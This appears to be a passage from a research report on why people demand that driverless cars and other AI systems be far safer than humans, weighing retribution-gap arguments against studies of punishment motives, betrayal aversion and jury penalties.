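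The aversion also appears with real products. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an experiment with 888 Americans in which more than a third were betrayal averse, and acceptance of a vaccine fell by 8–26% depending on the kind of betrayal. But people differ a good deal. In a money game that Aimone and colleagues ran with 56 students, 45% demanded better odds when another person could let them down than when the outcome depended on chance, while 32% did the opposite.

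If advocates sell driverless cars as a way to save lives, people may react to a fatal crash as they would to an airbag that killed someone, because a product sold as protection caused a death. Shariff and colleagues criticise the common promise that the cars will cut deaths by 90% or more. Advocates reached a figure of 94% by counting deaths immediately caused by human error, then assuming that automation would prevent all of them and introduce no new kinds of death. Promising a smaller reduction in deaths, or selling the cars on convenience, might therefore increase acceptance more than prosecuting an engineer would.

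However, a sense of betrayal can make people both avoid a product and want its maker punished. Koehler and Gershoff also found that people awarded fire victims larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had.

Loss of control is another plausible source of reluctance. Shariff and colleagues cite a review which found that people trust an algorithm less when they feel they have less control over its decisions. This would explain reluctance to give up driving better than reluctance to choose a driverless taxi over one with a driver, since a taxi passenger doesn't steer either way. But a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down or let them out, and a driverless taxi that obeyed such requests might reduce some of the reluctance.

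Distrust of the company is harder to separate from a demand for accountability. In a 2017 poll that Shariff and colleagues cite, 42% of people reluctant to ride in a driverless car gave lack of trust as a reason, 30% gave safety and 9% said they enjoyed driving. Those who gave lack of trust may have distrusted the software or the firm. Someone who expects a company to hide its failures may want inspections and published crash data without wanting an executive to suffer.

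People who never ride in self-driving cars also object to them. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) reports that perceived risks to bystanders and local communities may strongly affect acceptance, and identifies cars that obstruct emergency vehicles as a particularly emotional subject. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions to wait for confirmation from remote staff. Slotkin notes that no Waymo crashed and nobody was injured. There was no victim to demand punishment, but a city supervisor still called for a hearing, and some safety experts treated the episode as a warning.

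### When people choose the algorithm

These explanations would be less convincing if people disliked algorithms in every setting, because that alone could explain the results. Risch and Bambauer (2021), in *Worse than Human?*, found no such general dislike. They collected 3,971 usable responses from American online workers, each of whom read about one decision: a bank loan, admission to a clinical trial, a disputed traffic fine or a small coffee-shop prize. They randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision and let the respondent switch. They also varied the speed, cost and error rate of each.

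Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate, whether human or machine. When people knew neither error rate and the two were equal in speed and cost, they favoured the human by 65% to 35%. But when the algorithm was faster or cheaper, 65% chose it instead. Much of what looks like a preference for humans may therefore be a guess that humans make fewer mistakes.

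The algorithm was least popular for the traffic fine, where 44% chose it, compared with 58% for the loan. *Worse Than Human?* interprets this as a preference for humans when more is at stake, although a bank loan is also a serious matter. About a quarter of respondents also stayed with the less accurate decision-maker. *In Praise of Computation*, published in 2025, reports similarly mixed results. Its respondents split about equally between humans and algorithms. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

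None of the four decisions in Risch and Bambauer's survey involved a machine killing somebody. People wrongly refused a loan may want an appeal or an apology, but rarely a prison sentence for anyone. The survey cannot show that people would accept fatal errors as readily, but it does show that a safety record can overcome reluctance when people believe it and a wrong decision does them fairly little harm. In the driving studies, by contrast, participants knew exactly how safe the car was and still preferred the human.

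Dissatisfaction with human drivers has not made people much keener on AI drivers. Rafe and Das analysed a 2024 Pew Research Center national survey in which 49% of Americans said that people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier. Among people with similar general attitudes to AI, those more concerned about local driving rated AI drivers slightly better relative to human drivers. But those more concerned were also less enthusiastic about AI in daily life, which lowered their rating of AI drivers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Worry about human drivers seems to extend to the technology that might replace them. Rafe and Das also cite a synthesis of dozens of earlier studies in which trust was the best predictor of whether people accepted driverless cars.

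### Could a wish to punish produce demands this large?

In the safety margin model, the required margin is p × r/(1 + r), where p is the share of human-caused deaths that courts punish and r is the extra weight of an unpunished death. Neither Shariff and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how often courts punish drivers who kill, but we can ask how high p would have to be to produce the margins people demanded.

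For a required margin m, rearranging the formula gives r = m/(p − m). If p is no larger than m, no wish to punish is strong enough.

| Required safety margin | r needed if p = 0.2 | r needed if p = 0.5 | r needed if p = 0.9 | r needed if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.25 | about 0.13 | about 0.11 |
| 75% | impossible | impossible | 5 | 3 |
| 79% (deaths, China) | impossible | impossible | about 7 | 3.7 |
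| 82% (deaths, South Korea) | impossible | impossible | about 10 | 4.5 |
| 90% | impossible | impossible | impossible | 9 |

A wish to punish could easily make someone insist on a car that is 10% safer. For it to make them insist on one that is 75% safer, courts would have to punish someone for more than three-quarters of road deaths. Rafe and Das cite an official estimate of 36,640 road deaths in the United States in 2025, so a 75% margin would require punishment for about 27,500 deaths, and a 90% margin for about 33,000.

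Courts seem unlikely to come close. A driver who dies in a crash he caused cannot stand trial. Some crashes involve no crime, some drivers flee and are never found, and prosecutors cannot always prove their case. The conviction rate at trial would be misleading because it leaves out every death that never reached a court. Counting traffic tickets as punishment would raise p, but few bereaved families would regard a ticket as justice.

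Fear, distrust and a sense of betrayal have no such ceiling in the model, because they can add weight to every death that a machine causes. If someone counts each of these deaths as four ordinary ones, the required margin is 75% even without any wish to punish. If p is 0.2 and r is 1, the wish to punish reduces the weight needed for that margin from 4 to 3.6. Even an unlimited r would reduce it only to 3.2. So a missing culprit could add to the resistance, but other causes would have to account for most of it.

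Defenders of the retribution gap can reply that the model should not treat every unpunished death as missing a punishment. When a driver skids on black ice and kills someone, people may feel that there was nobody to punish. If courts punish someone for 20% of deaths and nobody wants punishment for another 60%, p is effectively 0.8. A 75% margin is then possible, although r would have to be 15. The reply also assumes that people feel a punishment is missing when a blameless machine kills, but not when a blameless human does. Danaher's claim that people look for a culprit whenever an agent causes harm does not explain this difference, because the driver is an agent too.

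Others might refuse to trade deaths against punishments. Someone who believes that no machine should kill unless a person can be held responsible could set the slider to 100 whatever the value of p. In these surveys, that answer looks the same as one from someone who is just terrified of the car.

People may also believe that courts punish drivers far more often than they do, because a trial for a fatal crash makes the news and a decision not to bring charges often goes unnoticed. Someone who thinks that every driver who kills goes to prison assumes a p of 1, and would demand a 75% margin with an r of 3. Even then, a 90% margin would require an r of 9, which means counting one unpunished death as heavily as ten punished ones.

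Researchers could test this by asking people how often they think courts punish drivers who kill, telling half of them the true figure, and then asking everyone how safe a driverless car would have to be. If mistaken beliefs about punishment cause the high demands, people who overestimated the figure should demand less safety once they learn the truth. But correcting a belief may not change what people demand. In the study that corrected people's views of their own driving, participants accepted the correction and still wanted the car to be just as safe.

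## The view that the demand should not decide policy

Even if such a study showed that people reject safer cars because they want someone to punish, a government would still have to decide how much that wish should count. Courts already disregard some strong public feelings, such as a crowd's wish to jail a suspect before trial. Several philosophers would give just as little weight to the wish for a culprit when a machine kills someone and nobody did wrong. By their reasoning, even a sincere and widespread wish to punish is a poor reason to keep a life-saving system off the road.

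### Kraaijeveld's debunking argument

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts Danaher's description of how people react when robots cause harm but denies that the reaction justifies punishing anyone.

He begins by classing retributive intuitions as what philosophers call deontological, meaning that they do not depend on an action's consequences.

Kraaijeveld takes the next step of his argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger makes punishment feel worthwhile in itself, and an angry person doesn't stop to calculate the benefits. But according to Wiegman, anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring them from doing harm again. Our ancestors would therefore have come to feel that punishment was good in itself whether or not it was. The feeling is like a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees. It may be 30 degrees outside, but the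 reading is no evidence of that. Kraaijeveld concludes that retributive intuitions are no evidence that punishment has any value beyond its effects.

Harm by a blameless machine adds a second problem. When there is no wrongdoer, the intuition has no object. Kraaijeveld calls this "pointing-to-nothing".

Kraaijeveld also warns that people who act on the intuition anyway are likely to hurt the wrong target. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres and braked hard in front of them. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with Herzberg's death. He admits that nobody can be certain what motivated the attackers.

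His remedy is for people to train themselves with "if-then" plans, which psychologists have studied as a way to weaken unwanted racial associations. His plan for robots is: if I learn of a harm by a robot and cannot find anyone to blame, then I will think that retribution is not the right response. He offers no experiment showing that this works on retributive feelings, and it is hard to imagine a bereaved family practising it.

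The evolutionary step may also discredit moral intuitions that have nothing to do with punishment. Parents presumably love their children because loved children were more likely to survive, yet few people conclude that a child's welfare matters only for its effects. Sympathy for strangers also has an evolutionary history, and the case for safer cars relies on it. Kraaijeveld accepts that his argument applies to every retributive intuition, including the feeling that a murderer should suffer, and he allows that another argument could justify retribution. The point about missing wrongdoers does not depend on a theory of evolution, and even a committed retributivist can accept it.

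### Choices nobody should have to answer for

Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) is about decisions in which every option breaks a moral obligation. A doctor with two dying patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, may have time to save only one. Whichever she chooses, she fails the other, and she may feel guilty for years even if she chose as well as anyone could.

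People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt and blame. Handing it over often just moves the distress to someone else, as when Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this spares people only if they accept that nobody has to answer for what the machine chose. If an inquiry traces every decision back to a hospital manager, the manager carries the burden again.

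The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. In his view, managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget are as responsible for a bad division as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision being delegated. Two farmers may be right to ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field, and they are not responsible for where she draws the line. He also doubts that anyone should take the blame for an impossible choice.

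Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. Few fatal errors by machines are likely to be tragic choices in this sense. When a car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, for example, the error does not come from weighing one obligation against another. Danaher is also more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work.

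His argument is stronger when applied to the official who has to approve the cars. In the hypothetical city, some of the 40 people whom driverless cars would kill each year would have survived if humans were driving. An official who approves the cars helps cause those deaths, while one who refuses leaves a larger number of other people to die. Delegation doesn't avoid this choice, because a human has to make it. But if the tragedy of a choice is a reason to be slow to blame the person who made it, we should be slow to blame the official too.

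### What is bad about a gap?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks when responsibility gaps occur and what harm they would do. In one of his examples, an engineer deploys an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to find or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her, because she was negligent. Königs concludes that a gap can occur only when nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who worry about gaps to say exactly when one would occur.

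If Königs is right, a responsibility gap protects only people who had already taken proper care. A careless company would still face blame, damages and punishment, all of which encourage companies to take care. This answers a common fear that companies will stop caring about safety if nobody is responsible for what their machines do.

Königs is equally unimpressed by Sparrow's claim that killing people without anyone to answer for it disrespects them. A government could honour the dead with a monument or a minute's silence, and could show more respect still by using whatever kills the fewest people. Königs extends this reasoning from weapons to self-driving cars. He thinks saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect. Relatives might reply that a monument doesn't explain why someone died, but an investigation could do that without finding a culprit.

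People can be frustrated when they want to blame somebody and cannot. Königs doubts that this frustration is serious enough to explain the alarm about responsibility gaps. He also finds it morally odd to wish that more people were guilty just so that others could have someone to blame. But he considers only the frustration itself, not its effects. If frustrated voters banned a safer car, the resulting deaths would be a serious harm, even though the voters' wish was odd.

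### What retributivists and victims can claim

A retributivist would not let a government waive a guilty person's punishment just because a trial would inconvenience a useful industry. Victims may also have their own claim to see the wrong answered. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute over responsibility gaps to an older disagreement about the "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to how others treat them. Kraaijeveld is asking victims to give up something valuable if resentment is an essential part of holding one another responsible, but much less if it is mostly a leftover from evolution.

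Even on the first view, resentment is a response to ill will or disregard. If a carefully tested system fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, its makers have shown neither. The retributivist's complaint, like the victim's, therefore applies only if someone has done wrong.

### Does the law lose respect when it ignores public feeling?

Another objection is that the law might suffer for ignoring retributive intuitions, even if Kraaijeveld is completely right about them. In *The utility of desert* (1997), Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argue that the law controls crime better when it punishes people as the community thinks they deserve. Robinson, on whose work Danaher based his warning about the rule of law, calls this standard "empirical desert", to distinguish it from what moral philosophers think people deserve.

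In *The Disutility of Injustice*, Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) explain how this might happen. A conviction shames an offender only if neighbours trust the court's judgment. Witnesses may stop coming forward and jurors may ignore their instructions if they think the system is unjust. People who are unsure whether something is wrong may also stop deferring to the law.

The researchers tested part of this in two experiments. In the first, 59 people rated eight statements about how they would behave or what they would conclude from a law or sentence, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). They then read seven real cases whose outcomes most people find unjust, and answered again as if they lived under a system that produced such outcomes. Their agreement that they would go back if they accidentally left a petrol station without paying fell from 7.05 to 5.69. But participants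 who answer the same questions twice may guess what the researchers hope to find.

The second experiment avoided this problem by asking each person only once. The researchers randomly assigned 207 people to read either the seven unjust outcomes or seven outcomes close to what the public thinks fair. Six of the eight answers differed significantly in the predicted direction. The table gives the average agreement for five of the statements.

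| Statement | After fair outcomes | After unjust outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| I would go back to the petrol station to correct my mistake | 6.63 | 5.63 |
| I would take a gun I found to the police | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| I would report someone who took an arrowhead from a historic site | 5.65 | 4.95 |
| A life sentence means the crime was terrible and the sentence deserved | 6.59 | 5.35 |
| Posting false comments is wrong if the law forbids it | 5.38 | 5.59 |

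These are moderate changes in what people said they would do, minutes after reading a series of shocking cases. The researchers acknowledge that stated intentions may not predict behaviour. Imagining an unfamiliar legal system may also have caused some of the drop in the first experiment. Before reading any cases, people in that experiment rated their willingness to hand in the gun at 6.66, well above the 5.40 that people in the second experiment gave after reading fair outcomes. But people were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so the ratings may have differed for other reasons.

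The choice of cases is a bigger limitation when applying the results to machines that kill. In five of the seven cases, the court had punished someone far more harshly than participants thought right. In the other two, an offender whom most participants wanted to punish severely received no sentence. None of the seven involved a court that declined to punish because nobody had done wrong. The results therefore count against jailing a scapegoat at least as much as they count against letting a company go free.

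Robinson and colleagues also report evidence that people hold back from punishing when an offender isn't culpable. In an earlier study, 88% of participants gave no punishment to people who had made a reasonable mistake about whether a sexual partner was under age. This restraint was incomplete in a larger survey by Robinson and colleagues, where the average sentence for a man who took an umbrella by mistake was 1.8 months, though one might have expected none. Participants in the same survey gave an average of 20.6 years to a person culpable for a killing by pit bulls, which the law treats as manslaughter.

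Critics of the theory ran seven original studies of its main hypotheses, described in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, and believe the results undermine it. Defenders reply that every alternative way of distributing punishment has worse flaws. Another difficulty is that people agree less about some crimes than others. When participants in the survey by Robinson and colleagues ranked crimes by blameworthiness, their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 for familiar crimes such as theft and murder but only 0.52 for cases that modern crime-control laws punish unusually harshly, such as drug offences. Deaths caused by AI are less familiar still, so there may be no shared intuition for the law to follow.

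### A system that halves deaths

Suppose that dosing errors by staff at a group of hospitals kill 100 patients a year, and an AI system would reduce this to 50. Its makers tested it thoroughly, warned the hospitals of its limits and monitored it closely, so nobody is culpable for the remaining 50 deaths.

Suppose also that 20 of the 100 deaths under the old arrangement came from gross carelessness, and that the courts punished someone for 5 of them. The old arrangement then let 15 wrongdoers escape each year, while the new one lets none. A retributivist who ignored the lives saved would still have reason to prefer the machine. They could prefer the old arrangement on retributive grounds only by valuing the five punishments enough to be glad of the crimes that made them possible, an attitude Königs finds odd.

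Robinson's argument could still count against the machine, because patients' families might lose some respect for courts that never convict anyone. To outweigh the machine's benefit, that loss of respect would have to cause more than 50 deaths a year through crime or other disobedience. *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law’s Moral Credibility* (2021) attributes the law's loss of moral credibility to a system that regularly departs from the public's sense of justice. A court that explains why nobody was at fault may not be departing from it.

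In a version of the case with one fact changed, the company learned during trials that the system miscalculated doses for small children, and it hid the problem to avoid a delay. Ten of the 50 deaths result from this error. There is no responsibility gap here, because the people who hid the error did wrong. Kraaijeveld's point about missing wrongdoers no longer applies, and only his more doubtful evolutionary argument remains. Families who want those people punished are asking for something that most legal systems already provide for.

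But even this demand is a weak reason to ban the system. It is a claim against the company, and a ban would cause the deaths of 50 other patients a year who have done nothing wrong. Correcting the error would reduce deaths to 40. If the company could not be trusted to correct it, a regulator might reasonably withdraw the system, but for safety rather than to satisfy the demand.

The case is harder if the company is guilty but prosecutors cannot prove it. A retributivist then has a real grievance, even if lives are saved. Few people would let 50 patients die each year to stop a guilty company from profiting, although someone who thinks justice must never give way could accept those deaths. Robinson's argument is also stronger here, since the public would see wrongdoers escape punishment. If this kept happening with large companies, people could plausibly lose some respect for the law.

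Much therefore depends on whether most deaths caused by AI resemble the first version of the hospital case or the second. Philosophers who agree on the facts may still classify a death differently. Königs blames an engineer who skips a routine test through ordinary carelessness, while Danaher's original argument holds that people deserve retribution only if they were at least grossly negligent. Danaher therefore finds more deaths for which no one deserves punishment.

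It may also be hard to tell deaths caused by negligence from deaths that happened despite enough care. Königs concedes that nobody knows exactly how much care the makers of a new technology owe, so courts will punish some people who did enough and excuse others who did not. Companies have an interest in making negligence look like an unavoidable accident. Danaher discusses the charge that Facebook did something similar when it cited the complexity of its advertising algorithm after the algorithm helped advertisers reach antisemites. He wants an open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice to a machine. But he also thinks an opaque system is sometimes better for tragic choices, because it spares people from confronting each trade-off. The same opacity could hide a company's negligence from investigators.

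The first death from an unforeseeable error may have no wrongdoer, but if the company learns the cause and doesn't fix it, the company is to blame for later deaths. Investigators could count how many fatal errors came from faults the company already knew about. If most did, the public would usually be right to look for a wrongdoer, and the case for disregarding its demand for punishment would apply to only a minority of deaths.

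## Whether people punish for desert or for safety

After a fatal AI error, people who look for a wrongdoer may want someone to suffer, or may only want the error never to happen again. A software fix can prevent a repeat but cannot provide retribution. Asking people which they want doesn't help much, since they tend to agree with every reason for punishment researchers offer. Psychologists have therefore studied which facts change the punishments people choose.

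### Sentences that ignore deterrence

Some facts about a crime matter only to someone who punishes to deter. If embezzlers are hard to catch, for example, deterrence requires longer sentences for those who are caught, because other would-be embezzlers expect to get away with it. Deterrence also favors a harsher sentence when newspapers will report it, since more people will learn from it. A retributivist ignores both facts and considers how much harm the offender did and why. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) varied the two kinds of fact separately.

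In their first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about either an embezzler or a man who illegally dumped toxic waste. In another version, the embezzler either sent the money to his company's underpaid foreign workers or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. The researchers also varied how hard such crimes were to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. The students rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7.

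| | Offender deserves less | Offender deserves more |
|---|---|---|
| Little need to deter | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Strong need to deter | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The punishment the offender deserved changed the average by about 1.3 points, while the need for deterrence changed it by about 0.1, which could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 329 students, combined the manipulations to make them stronger. The average rose from 2.9 (three or four weeks in jail) for the offender who deserved less punishment to 5.0 (a year) for the one who deserved more. The need for deterrence again had no effect, although the students had clearly noticed which crimes were hard to detect.

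The researchers then asked 96 of these students to sentence the offender twice more, once according to desert and once for deterrence. Sentencing by desert gave an average of 3.7, almost the same as the 3.8 they had chosen unprompted. Sentencing for deterrence raised the average to 4.8, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. The students seem to have understood deterrence as just being tougher. Someone who calls for a deterrent sentence after a fatal crash may likewise have no particular theory about how to prevent another crash.

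The third experiment is more encouraging for the makers of safer machines. It first asked 351 students how much effort a company should put into catching an unknown embezzler and into preventing similar crimes. Prevention averaged 5.5 out of 7 and catching the culprit 4.2. The students chose a sentence only after learning that the company had found the culprit, and they again based it on desert. A death with no culprit is more like the first stage of this experiment than the second. With nobody to sentence, people may care most about prevention, which a safer car already provides. But the students knew that somebody was guilty, and embezzlement is much less upsetting than a death.

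Later studies mostly support the finding about sentences. The editorial *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* (2022) introduces nine preregistered studies that tested the idea in new ways. In one, Molho and colleagues replaced the crimes with everyday misbehaviour. People punished more when the offence was worse, but not when more people would see the punishment. The editorial combined eight of the nine studies and found a small to medium effect in favour of retribution, somewhat larger than is typical in social psychology. The clearest exception was a study of German children aged about nine, who found retributive and preventive punishments equally appropriate.

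All nine studies used Western samples, and the editors knew of no attempt to replicate the finding elsewhere. That is a problem for this report, because some of the best evidence on how safe people want driverless cars to be comes from China and South Korea.

### What people want to know before sentencing

Researchers can also study why people punish by seeing what they ask about first. *An eye for an eye…* (Jarrett, 2006) summarises a 2006 study by Carlsmith in which 42 students had to punish a criminal and could choose five kinds of information about the case. They tended to begin with facts relevant to retribution, such as how much harm the criminal had caused and how much of it he intended. When Carlsmith chose the information at random for other students, those who received facts of this kind were more confident in their sentences. Carlsmith told Jaffe in *Why people punish* that "people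 don't seem to know why they punish."

The sample of 42 students was small, but the result held up in three later online studies in Western Europe. *A closer look at an eye for an eye* (Keller, Oswald and colleagues, 2010) used a version of the experiment that made retribution less likely to rank first. The changes strongly affected the results, but retribution remained the most important motive in all three studies.

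Rehren and Zisman (2022), in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, used a similar method with 342 people in the United Kingdom and crimes as serious as murder. Participants chose five facts from a list of 12, four of which were relevant to retribution, four to deterrence and four to incapacitation. The first choice earned its motive 5 points, the second 4, and so on down to 1. Of these 15 points, people who received no special instructions gave an average of 9.18 to retribution, 5.57 to incapacitation and 0.25 to deterrence.

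More than a third of the points therefore went to questions such as whether the offender was likely to do it again. People who put retribution first still wanted to know about danger. The equivalent question about a driverless car is whether the rest of the fleet has the same fault. A company that could answer it convincingly would give people part of what they want to know.

The low score for deterrence may be misleading. Rehren and Zisman discuss a criticism by Goodwin and Benforado, who argue that supposedly retributive facts, such as the harm a crime did, also matter to deterrence, since society has more reason to deter a very harmful crime. People can also see more easily why intent matters to a sentence than why the national frequency of burglary does. Rehren and Zisman asked a second group to think carefully before each choice, and this made no reliable difference to their choices.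 But that group spent only about four seconds longer on each choice, which is hardly enough to test whether reflection would make people less retributive.

### Punishing when nothing can be gained

If people punish only for the practical benefits, they should stop when there are none. Aharoni and Fridlund tested this in 2012 by describing a crime for which punishment would have almost no practical benefit and asking 47 people what should happen to the offender. Whenever a participant gave a practical reason for punishing him, the researchers pointed out that it didn't apply. According to Rehren and Zisman, most participants still recommended punishment while admitting that they had no practical reason and could not put any other reason into words.

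Rehren and Zisman are cautious about this study because it was small and exploratory and some participants did not react this way. Another problem is that people who are told a criminal poses no further danger can accept it for the sake of the interview without believing it.

Games with real money partly avoid this problem. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* introduces nine studies, and in one of them Nockur and colleagues let players punish one another either openly or in secret. Secret punishment cannot teach anyone a lesson, because the target never learns of it. Players still punished most when they could do it in secret, especially if only one member of the group could punish. But the sums in such games are usually small, so players give up little by punishing, whereas a city that gave up a safer car for the sake of punishment would lose lives.

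Some people also support extra punishment that adds no time in prison in practice, such as a second life sentence for a murderer already serving one. The experiments in *Punishment after Life* found support for consecutive life sentences, and supporters were less satisfied than opponents when a serious offender received only one. Supporters might have wanted the second sentence to guard against early release, so the experiments included questions about parole to test or rule out that explanation.

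### From crimes to accidents

Nearly all these offenders meant to do wrong. Carlsmith and colleagues chose cases in which the offender was plainly culpable because they wanted to know why people punish someone they have already judged guilty. Most deaths caused by AI will probably not involve anyone comparable to the man who dumped toxic waste for profit.

The results may even count against a strong demand for punishment after such deaths. If people punish according to what an offender deserves, they should want little punishment when nobody deserves any. Danaher's retribution gap depends on people still wanting punishment after they learn that nobody did wrong, and experiments about obvious wrongdoers can't show that they do.

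Intent affects how much people punish. An Italian study of tax evasion, described in the 2022 editorial, found that punishment depended more on whether the evasion was intentional than on how hard it was to detect. This suggests that people would be more lenient towards the maker of a driverless car, which does not intend a crash, than towards most of the offenders in these experiments.

An unusual cause of a crime can also change people's motive for punishing it. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, varied how serious a crime was and how likely the offender was to commit another. Sentences rose with seriousness but did not depend on the risk of another crime. The exception was a man whose violence resulted from a brain tumour, whom people wanted to lock up to prevent further harm rather than because he deserved it.

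A tumour resembles a software fault more than greed does, because both explain the harm without showing that anyone chose to do wrong. If people reason about a faulty car as they did about this man, they will want it off the road until engineers fix it. That could still delay a safer car, but the delay would end with a repair rather than a trial. One case about a human patient is weak evidence for this, and a car, unlike a tumour, has designers and sellers who could be blamed.

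### Penalties that remove a safer product

Experiments on product injuries are closer to the question of safer AI, because the defendant is a company that makes something useful. In *Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law*, Baron and Ritov (1993) asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties for hypothetical injuries. Their most relevant cases concerned harm from vaccines and birth control pills, as described in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman, 1999).

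In one case, Baron and Ritov told participants that a higher penalty would make companies try harder to make safer products. In a second case, a higher penalty would make the company more likely to withdraw its product, leaving less safe products on the market. Someone who cared only about safety would want a high penalty in the first case and a low one, or none, in the second. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both.

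The driverless taxi company in the hypothetical city could easily be in the same position as the second manufacturer. A large award after a fatal crash might be worthwhile if it led the company to improve its sensors, but if it drove the company out of the city, 60 more people would die each year. Jurors who behaved like these participants would award the same amount in both cases.

Jurors might be glad to have driverless cars and still think that a penalty's later effects have no bearing on what the company owes. A city could therefore lose a safer technology through a series of penalties that each seemed fair, without anybody deciding to get rid of it. That supports the worry about angry juries more than the worry about having no one to blame.

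Participants may have had other reasons for ignoring the consequences. Companies often threaten to withdraw products when they face penalties, and participants may not have believed that this company would do it. Judges may also think that a court should consider only what the defendant did and leave the supply of vaccines to health officials, even if they might themselves vote to keep the vaccine on sale. Equal penalties could also both be too small to drive anyone out of business.

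But a second result makes disbelief a less likely explanation. Baron and Ritov also described a case in which the penalty could not affect anyone's behaviour, because it was secret and the company was insured and about to close. Participants still did not reduce the penalty.

They also awarded different compensation for an injury depending on whether people or nature had caused it. So people seem to care about the cause itself, even when deciding what the victim should receive. This bears on whether a death caused by a blameless machine feels like a death by lightning, though a self-driving car is not clearly a human cause or a natural one.

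Another study that Sunstein and colleagues describe, by Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, comes closest to testing a choice between safety and accountability. Participants, including judges and legislators, set penalties for dumping hazardous waste. Most again chose the same penalty whether it would make companies more careful or make them stop producing something beneficial. They also preferred making companies clean up their own waste, even if it threatened nobody, to spending the same money on far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed.

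These people gave up some safety so that each company would clean up its own pollution. The resident who prefers human drivers because courts can punish them makes a similar trade. But cleaning up is not a punishment, and it is reasonable to object to making one company pay for another's pollution. The study also doesn't show how much safety people would give up. In the safety margin model, that amount depends on r, the extra weight of an unpunished death. Experiments that measure prison terms or fines can't be used to estimate r, because their participants never have to choose between punishing someone and saving a life.

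### Penalties designed to deter

Economists have a precise answer to how large a penalty should be. Suppose a company does $200,000 of harm to each of five people, but only one of them ever wins compensation. If it pays that person $200,000, it escapes four-fifths of the cost of the harm and has too little reason to take care. It should therefore pay $1 million. In general, if a proportion d of victims succeed and each suffers harm H, the company should pay each successful victim H/d. Compensation covers H, so punitive damages should be

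H × (1/d − 1).

Sunstein and colleagues tested whether ordinary people think this way by giving three cases to each of 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona. In one, a child swallowed pills from a bottle with a cap falsely labelled "childproof". In the others, a surgeon botched a leg operation and a car's steering failed. A jury had already awarded each victim $200,000 in compensation. The researchers told participants that 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such victims got compensation, and asked how much the defendant should pay in punitive damages.

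| Victims who get compensation | Punitive damages that deterrence requires | Typical award by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $893,769 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,268 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |

The awards barely changed, and the small differences were in the wrong direction and not statistically significant. The "typical" awards are averages that limit the influence of a few enormous ones. The researchers made the proportion of successful victims hard to miss, since it was the only number that varied between versions of a case. Exxon paid for this study while it was contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The design and full results are public, but Exxon had an interest in showing that jurors set punitive damages badly.

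To check whether the participants cared about deterrence but didn't know how it works, the researchers questioned 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, who had studied the theory in their first year. One question was about a construction worker injured by his employer's "grotesquely reckless" safety practices. A jury awarded him $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The judge then cancelled the punitive damages because there was essentially no chance that the worker would have gone uncompensated. The judge was right by the economists' formula, since d was 1, but 84% of the students disagreed with the decision.

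A second question was about setting higher tax penalties in Utah than in California to make up for a shortage of tax inspectors in Utah. Three-quarters of the students rejected the policy. They may have objected to treating taxpayers in the two states differently, or just disliked the tax authority. The result in the worker's case is harder to attribute to other motives, because cancelling the award made no difference to anyone's safety under the theory the students had learned.

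The worker's case also resembles what could happen after a driverless car crash. The car usually records the collision, and everyone knows which company runs it, so nearly every victim could make a claim. That puts d close to 1, and the formula then allows almost no punitive damages. If the company was reckless, the public may find that outrageous, even if compensation alone would encourage the company to be careful.

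We can be much less sure how people would treat a careful company. The employer in the worker's case was reckless, and all three companies in the Phoenix study had knowingly ignored a danger. One internal memo included a complaint that engineers "worry too much". These companies resemble the one that hid its dosing error from hospitals, so the results are little evidence of how people would treat a company that tested its system thoroughly and still caused deaths. Researchers could rerun the vaccine cases with a manufacturer that had done everything right. If people then lowered the penalty when a higher one would remove the product from the market, the makers of safer AI would have much less to fear from juries.

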